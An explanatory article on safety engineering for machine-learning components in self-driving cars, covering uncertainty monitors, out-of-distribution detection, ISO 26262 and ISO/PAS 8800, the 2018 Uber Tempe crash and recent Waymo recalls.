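By this formula, training on 22 billion images instead of 1.2 million, about 18,000 times as many, lowers the failure rate from 36% to 23%. Some of that gain may come from model size, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger. Most of the CLIP models did worse than the formula predicts for the amount of data they used. DINOv2, which is trained on curated images without captions, had the best result, 10.3%. SigLIP, a vision-language model, nearly matched it but used about 155 times as much data. Six people who sorted masked images into ten categories stayed above 93% even with the heaviest masks, while several models got much worse with even the lightest. Large pretrained models have improved robustness overall, but developers still have to test for each shift.

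### Why softmax confidence misleads

The simplest run-time monitor relies on the network's own confidence. A classifier computes a score z for each category, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), normally with T = 1.

Scores of 6, 2 and 1 give the leading category a probability of 97.6%. But this probability only compares the categories the network was trained on, with no allowance for "none of these". It can also rise as an input becomes less like the training data, because a ReLU network is piecewise linear and, far from that data, its scores can keep growing in proportion to the distance. Doubling the three scores raises the leading probability to 99.96% without adding any information about the input.

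Temperature scaling corrects some of this overconfidence by using a larger T. With T = 2, the original scores give 82.1% instead of 97.6%. Developers choose T using labelled images kept out of training, so that about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are right. The leading category stays the same, so the method doesn't correct any wrong answers. A T that suits clear weather also may not suit snow.

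An ensemble uses several separately trained networks and treats disagreement among them as uncertainty. A cheaper version, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network many times with different neurons randomly switched off. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, did this 128 times per image with a network that steered a simulated car. One of their measures, mutual information, is

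H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

where the entropy H is high when a prediction spreads its probability over many answers. If half the runs favour left with certainty and half favour right, the measure is high. If every run is evenly split between left and right, it is zero, because the runs agree that the image is ambiguous. In preliminary results, mutual information changed significantly up to five seconds before crashes.

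Michelmore and colleagues described the method as real-time because a desktop computer kept up with the simulator's six or so images a second. In their workshop paper, Mohseni and colleagues thought the 128 passes took too much computation for run-time use. Both judgements are reasonable for their setting. At the simulator's speed of about 15 miles an hour, the car moves roughly a metre between images. At motorway speed it would move about five metres, and a camera that delivers 30 images a second would require 3,840 passes a second. Faster hardware has since made this less of an obstacle, but the method still takes many times the computation of a single pass.

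### Predicting steering errors from saliency maps

In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) tested a monitor that needs less computation. They trained PilotNet, NVIDIA's steering network, on 54,000 images from one front camera. For each image, they made a saliency map of the pixels that influenced PilotNet, then trained a second network of the same design to predict PilotNet's steering error from the map. They used a weakly trained PilotNet to make the maps because a well-trained one would have made too few errors for the second network to learn from. For comparison, they trained another predictor on the camera images themselves.

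They counted a steering error of more than five degrees as a failure. The table gives the share of failures that each predictor caught.

| Steering-wheel angle | From saliency maps | From camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped most on gentle bends, perhaps because they show what PilotNet responded to, which the camera image alone does not. Even there, the monitor missed 58% of failures. Mohseni and colleagues thought their results compared well with those in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018), which trained a predictor on differences between a driving model's manoeuvres and a human driver's. But the 2019 experiment was preliminary, and its results include no false-alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that raised the alarm on every image would catch every failure.

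### Selective prediction

The false-alarm rate matters because a monitor improves safety by rejecting some of the model's answers, which is called selective prediction, and a false alarm rejects a correct answer. Suppose a classifier gets 500 of 10,000 inputs wrong. A monitor that catches 80% of the errors but also rejects 5% of the correct answers would reject 400 wrong answers and 475 correct ones.

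| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 9,025 | 475 | 9,500 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 9,125 | 875 | 10,000 |

Among the accepted answers, the error rate is 100 in 9,125, or 1.1%, down from 5% without the detector. Coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer, falls to 91%. More than half of the rejections are false alarms. At 30 images a second, the detector would reject 2.6 of them, far too many for a car to ask the driver to step in each time.

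The improvement also depends on input conditions staying the same. Suppose that in fog the classifier gets 2,000 of 10,000 inputs wrong and the detector catches only half of these errors, while still rejecting 5% of correct answers. Of the 8,600 answers it accepts, 1,000 are wrong, an error rate of 11.6%. That is more than ten times the rate the engineers measured in clear weather, but coverage is still 86%, so the number of rejections is a poor guide to the error rate. This can easily happen because fog may cause classification errors and distort the classifier's confidence at the same time.

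### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detectors address this weakness by looking for unfamiliar inputs instead of uncertain answers. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* sorts them into three families.

Distance-based detectors compare the network's internal representation of an input with its representations of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, gives more weight to differences in directions where the training data vary little. Classification-based detectors use the classifier's outputs, often after extra training on unrelated images. In outlier exposure, for example, developers train the network to assign equal probability to every category when given such an image. Density-based detectors use a generative model to estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution, but these models can assign high probability to images unlike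 any in their training data, especially simple ones.

Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Learning for Generalizable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed a detector with reject classes. They first trained an ordinary classifier, then added five extra outputs for CIFAR-10, or ten for CIFAR-100, and continued training on a mixture of labelled images and unlabelled outliers. Each outlier was labelled with the reject class the network already put it in, or with a random reject class if the network put it in an ordinary category. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) compares this to clustering, since clear outliers end up in one class while those that resemble the labelled images keep receiving random labels. In use, the detector adds up the probabilities of the reject classes, which takes only a single pass through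 the network.

The following results show how many familiar images each method wrongly rejected when its threshold was set to catch 95% of outliers.

| Familiar images | Outliers | Softmax confidence | Outlier exposure | Reject classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 28.49% | 8.41% | 3.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 43.12% | 26.59% | 30.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 69.33% | 52.61% | 18.22% |
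| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 65.12% | 59.96% | 57.79% |

Reject classes worked very well on photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. Their advantage shrank or disappeared when the outliers came from CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures but different categories. A monitor that rejects 58% of familiar images is useless in a car. Yet near-outliers are probably more dangerous on the road, where an unknown sign is likely to resemble a known one. In 2022, *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* still listed them as an open problem.

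The choice of training outliers also affected detection. Mohseni and colleagues took theirs from Tiny Images, the collection from which the CIFAR sets came. When they used ImageNet pictures instead, the probability that the CIFAR-10 detector would score a random outlier above a random familiar image fell from 97.37% to 90.40%. Other methods depended even more on knowing the outliers in advance. When Mohseni and colleagues mixed outliers from five sources, this probability fell by 25.84 percentage points for a Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-100, and by less than half a point for reject classes.

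### Detectors of adversarial examples

Many early detectors of adversarial examples looked for side effects of known attacks, such as unusual statistics or classifications that changed after slight blurring of the image. Their inventors often tested them on attacks designed to fool only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for a change to the image that fools both. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods.

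Related defences tried to clean up each image before classification, for example by compressing it. Many appeared to work because they included random steps or operations without a usable gradient, which attacks use to work out how to change each pixel. This blocked those attacks but left the classifier's mistakes in place, and attackers found them by approximating the gradient or doing without it. A sound evaluation therefore has to include attacks designed for each defence, and even then it covers only the attacks that somebody has thought of.

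### Frequency and harm

To get from these experiments to the risk of an accident, an engineer would need something like

risk = Σ over conditions s of p(s) × e(s) × h(s),

where p(s) is how often the condition occurs on the road, e(s) is the error rate in it, and h(s) is the average harm from an error. Benchmarks estimate only e(s), and only for the conditions that researchers chose to include. If a detector misses 20% of pedestrians in snow, this adds 0.02 percentage points to its overall miss rate where snow accounts for 0.1% of encounters with pedestrians, and 2 points where it accounts for 10%. The benchmark score is identical in both places.

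The scores also do not reflect harm, since they count all mistakes equally. The steering experiment came closer to driving, but its five-degree threshold did not vary with speed. An error of that size is harmless at walking pace but can take a car out of its lane within about two seconds at motorway speed.

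## Standards, crashes and the step from a safe model to a safe vehicle

Whether a wrong prediction injures anyone depends on the rest of the vehicle, such as the path-planning software and the brakes, and on any person who is supposed to take over. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* treats safety as a property of the whole system and dependability as a property of one unit, and it deliberately covers only the unit. Engineers who follow the road-vehicle standards start with the possible accident and work down to the unit.

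### From a hazard to a test

Under ISO 26262, engineers begin with a hazard analysis, listing events that could hurt people, such as a car failing to brake for a pedestrian. They rate each event by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. These ratings determine the event's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Engineers then set a safety goal for each hazard, such as requiring the car to brake for people in its path. They refine the goal into functional requirements, then technical ones, then hardware and software requirements, all of which inherit the ASIL.

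Software development then follows the V-model. Engineers work down the left arm of the V, turning the software requirements into an architecture of connected components, then a design for each unit, then code, and checking each step against the one before. They work up the right arm by testing the units, the integrated components, and finally the complete software against its safety requirements. A higher ASIL requires more rigour. At level C, for example, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation, in which a faulty system keeps working with reduced functions, and at level D it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy. The work ends in a safety case, a documented argument that links the test results back to the hazards.

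This chain breaks at the unit design of a pedestrian detector, because nobody can specify in pixels what a pedestrian looks like. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) proposed relaxing the demand for a complete specification in such cases. Engineers would instead specify the training data and add partial rules where they can. For example, a rule that pedestrians are no more than nine feet tall would let the software reject anything taller as a false detection.

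### How much of ISO 26262 still applies

Salay's team also reviewed the 75 software techniques in the standard's 2011 edition, 34 for single units and 41 for the architecture. Some unit-level techniques work unchanged on a neural network, such as testing inputs at the edge of the permitted range. A code walk-through needs adapting. About 40% of the unit-level techniques do not apply to a network, including a rule against using one variable name for several purposes.

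*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* repeats the 40% as a share of "software safety methods", though the figure covers only the 34 techniques for units. Forty per cent of 34 is about 14, less than a fifth of all 75 techniques. But this smaller share assumes, as Salay and colleagues did, that programmers write the architecture in ordinary code and use learned models only inside units. If a single network does everything from camera to steering wheel, most of the architectural techniques cannot be applied either.

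Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, looked more closely at verification and testing, which they regarded as the core of safety assurance. They worked from a list of 83 methods and gave more weight to those the standard recommends more strongly. For each ASIL a, the share of methods that remain usable is

S(a) = Σ C(m) R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a), summed over the methods m,

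where C(m) is 1 if the method still works under a given condition and 0 if it doesn't, and R(m, a) is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one. Averaged over the four levels, the results were:

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

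The second case hardly affects testing, because a tester needs to know the right answer but not how the model reached it. Inspections and walk-throughs, however, require someone to follow the model's logic.

A neural pedestrian detector has neither a full specification nor an interpretable design, and the table does not cover this combination. If a method must appear in both rows to be usable for such a detector, between 0% and 26% of verification methods and between 49% and 52% of testing methods remain usable. A safety case for the detector therefore has to rely mostly on tests, even though good test coverage is hard to achieve.

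### Newer standards

ISO has since revised ISO 26262. ISO 21448, which covers systems that perform inadequately without malfunctioning, became a full standard in 2022. ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary specification published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It adapts both standards to a learned component's life cycle, from safety requirements and dataset design to testing and monitoring after release.

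These documents narrow the five gaps but do not close them. Engineers now have a recognised process for specifying data and for watching a model in service, which helps with design specification and run-time monitoring. However, following a process cannot make a network transparent or prove that it recognises every pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800 also does not set an error rate at which a detector is good enough, so developers have to justify one for their own vehicle.

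### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

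| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, at times unknown object | Stationary, or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
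| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Braking withheld for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert and plan for a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, when the car was about 350 feet away. But the software never labelled her a pedestrian, and each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It therefore could not calculate her speed and kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the neighbouring lane. A correct label might not have been enough, because the planner did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from an unbroken record of positions for someone consistently labelled a pedestrian.

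The braking rules then delayed the car's response. Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. To avoid violent reactions to false alarms, the software withheld braking for one second in an emergency and did not alert the operator. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking no longer could, so the car sounded an alert, planned a gentle slowdown and hit the woman at 39 mph.

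A rough calculation shows what was at stake. At 1.2 seconds before impact the car was moving at 19.3 m/s, and the recorded speeds put it about 22.3 metres from the woman. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 m/s, or about 17 mph.

But with the limit on how quickly braking could build up, the impact would still have been at more than 30 mph. Uber later removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking even when it could only make a crash less severe, and quadrupled the limit on build-up.

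The last protection was the operator in the driver's seat. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators contributed to the crash.

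### Fallbacks and the people in them

Only some of these failures fall within the survey's three strategies.

| Failure | Relevant strategy |
|---|---|
| Wrong and unstable labels | Enhanced robustness, or run-time error detection |
| No goal of crossing mid-block | Inherently safe design, if the specification had included such crossings |
| Position history lost with each new label | None: a flaw in how the software tracked objects between classifications |
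| Braking withheld | None |
| Factory emergency braking switched off | None |
| Distracted operator working alone | None: a matter for procedural safeguards |

A run-time monitor could have detected the changing labels about four seconds before impact, but a warning would have helped only if the braking software or an attentive person had acted on it. The car's software detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact but did almost nothing in response.

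The car already had a better fallback. Volvo, which built it, had fitted automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but this was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and Volvo had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, ran a similar test on a closed course, and the car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

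Uber had also weakened its procedural safeguards. About five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Research cited by the NTSB shows that people are worse at noticing failures in a system that seldom fails. The survey's strategies therefore conflict with a fallback that relies on a driver, because the better the model becomes, the less likely the driver is to be watching when it fails.

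The workshop paper by Mohseni and colleagues left procedural safeguards to future work, and the survey's main table omits them. A team could therefore cover all nine categories on the checklist without asking whether the operator was looking at the road. When Uber resumed testing, it put a second person in each car and installed a camera system that chimed and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

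A driverless car has to provide its own fallback, usually by stopping somewhere reasonably safe. The fallback can itself cause harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a sensible response to many faults, but the software had not detected her under the car.

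### Crash rates and recalls

Driverless fleets have since driven enough miles to be compared with human drivers. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, examined 56.7 million miles driven with no one behind the wheel. They estimated human crash rates from police reports and mileage data for the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%).

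This is good evidence that the cars reduced serious injuries on those streets, though it comes from the company and excludes freeways. The study covered too few miles to show whether they reduced deaths. The US has roughly 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would average about 0.7 deaths over the distance in the study. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the human rate, a fleet would need to drive about 3 ÷ (1.3 per 100 million), or 230 million miles, without a death.

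Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that happens not to hurt anyone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, where a child could step out from behind the bus. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether that recall had worked (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said its correction was fully in place. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so these incidents would add nothing to a crash rate.

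Later that month Waymo issued two more recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they covered 4,488 vehicles and describes cars that had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* adds that three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame, and that Waymo was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane fault. Such a failure could come from perception, if the car misses a traffic cone, or from planning, if it detects the cone but misjudges which lane is closed.

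A fleet can have a low crash rate and still have faults like these, just as a model can have a low average error and still fail in fog. The cars in a fleet may also all run the same software, so one flaw can affect thousands of them, whereas a human driver who misunderstands a police signal affects one car.

### End-to-end driving

Salay and colleagues advised against letting one network handle the whole task from sensors to steering. Such a network has no stable components to inspect, and retraining can rearrange any internal structure it has. Mohseni et al. similarly suggest splitting large models into smaller ones with narrower tasks.

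Much of the industry has gone in the opposite direction. Tesla said in its release notes for version 12 of its driving software, which reached customers in early 2024, that a single end-to-end network for city streets had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. A driver must supervise that software, which brings back the problem of keeping drivers attentive. In December 2025 Waymo described a compromise in which engineers can train its large model end to end, but the model also outputs objects and road features, and a separate layer checks the planned path. In January 2026 NVIDIA, where four of the survey's six authors had worked, presented a system in which an end-to-end network drives and a conventional safety system runs alongside it.

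The last two designs resemble another proposal in the 2017 paper, a "safety envelope" that restricts a learned component to behaviour known to be safe. A checker of this kind can reject a path that runs into a detected obstacle, but not one that runs into a pedestrian neither system has detected.

Under ISO 26262, developers argue that a system is safe mainly by showing that their process was rigorous and that requirements can be traced through the design. Makers of end-to-end systems cannot trace requirements through the network in the same way, so they have to rely more on simulation, independent checks and results on the road. Road results measure harm directly, but they arrive only after the public has been exposed to the risk, and a major software update may make the older miles less relevant.

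### Limited domains and combined safeguards

The survey recommends limiting the conditions in which a learned component operates. Uber had done so by running its software only on mapped routes, at up to 45 mph, and ruling out heavy rain and snow. The fleet had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, which happened well within these limits. Roads, speeds and weather are poor predictors of what people will do, and Uber's operators regularly met pedestrians crossing mid-block.

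A lower speed limit would have helped differently, by leaving more time to react and making any impact less severe. When Uber resumed testing, it kept to a one-mile loop and drove no faster than 25 mph. At 25 mph, a car has about a third of the kinetic energy it has at 44 mph. California's freeway ban likewise keeps Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes, but they may still meet a police officer directing traffic on a city street.

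The survey's other main recommendation is to combine diverse strategies, because no single technique is free of errors. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail together. Suppose that a detector and a backup each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. If the failures have a correlation ρ, the probability is

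P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p), with p = 0.01.

A correlation of 0.1 between the two detectors' failures raises the chance that both fail to about 1 in 900, eleven times what it would be if they failed independently. Darkness, unusual clothing or a gap in shared training data could easily produce such a correlation. Salay and colleagues therefore suggested using redundant pedestrian detectors with different models and training sets, so that disagreement between them would reveal a possible failure.

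*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* counts overlap between techniques as an advantage, since pretraining, for example, can improve both a model's robustness and its detection of unfamiliar inputs. That saves work, but a detector and a monitor built on the same pretrained network may also fail on the same inputs. Complete separation is difficult, as the conflict between Volvo's and Uber's radars showed. The advice to diversify is sound as long as engineers test the components together, measuring how often the monitor misses the detector's errors and checking whether the fallback still works in conditions where both fail.
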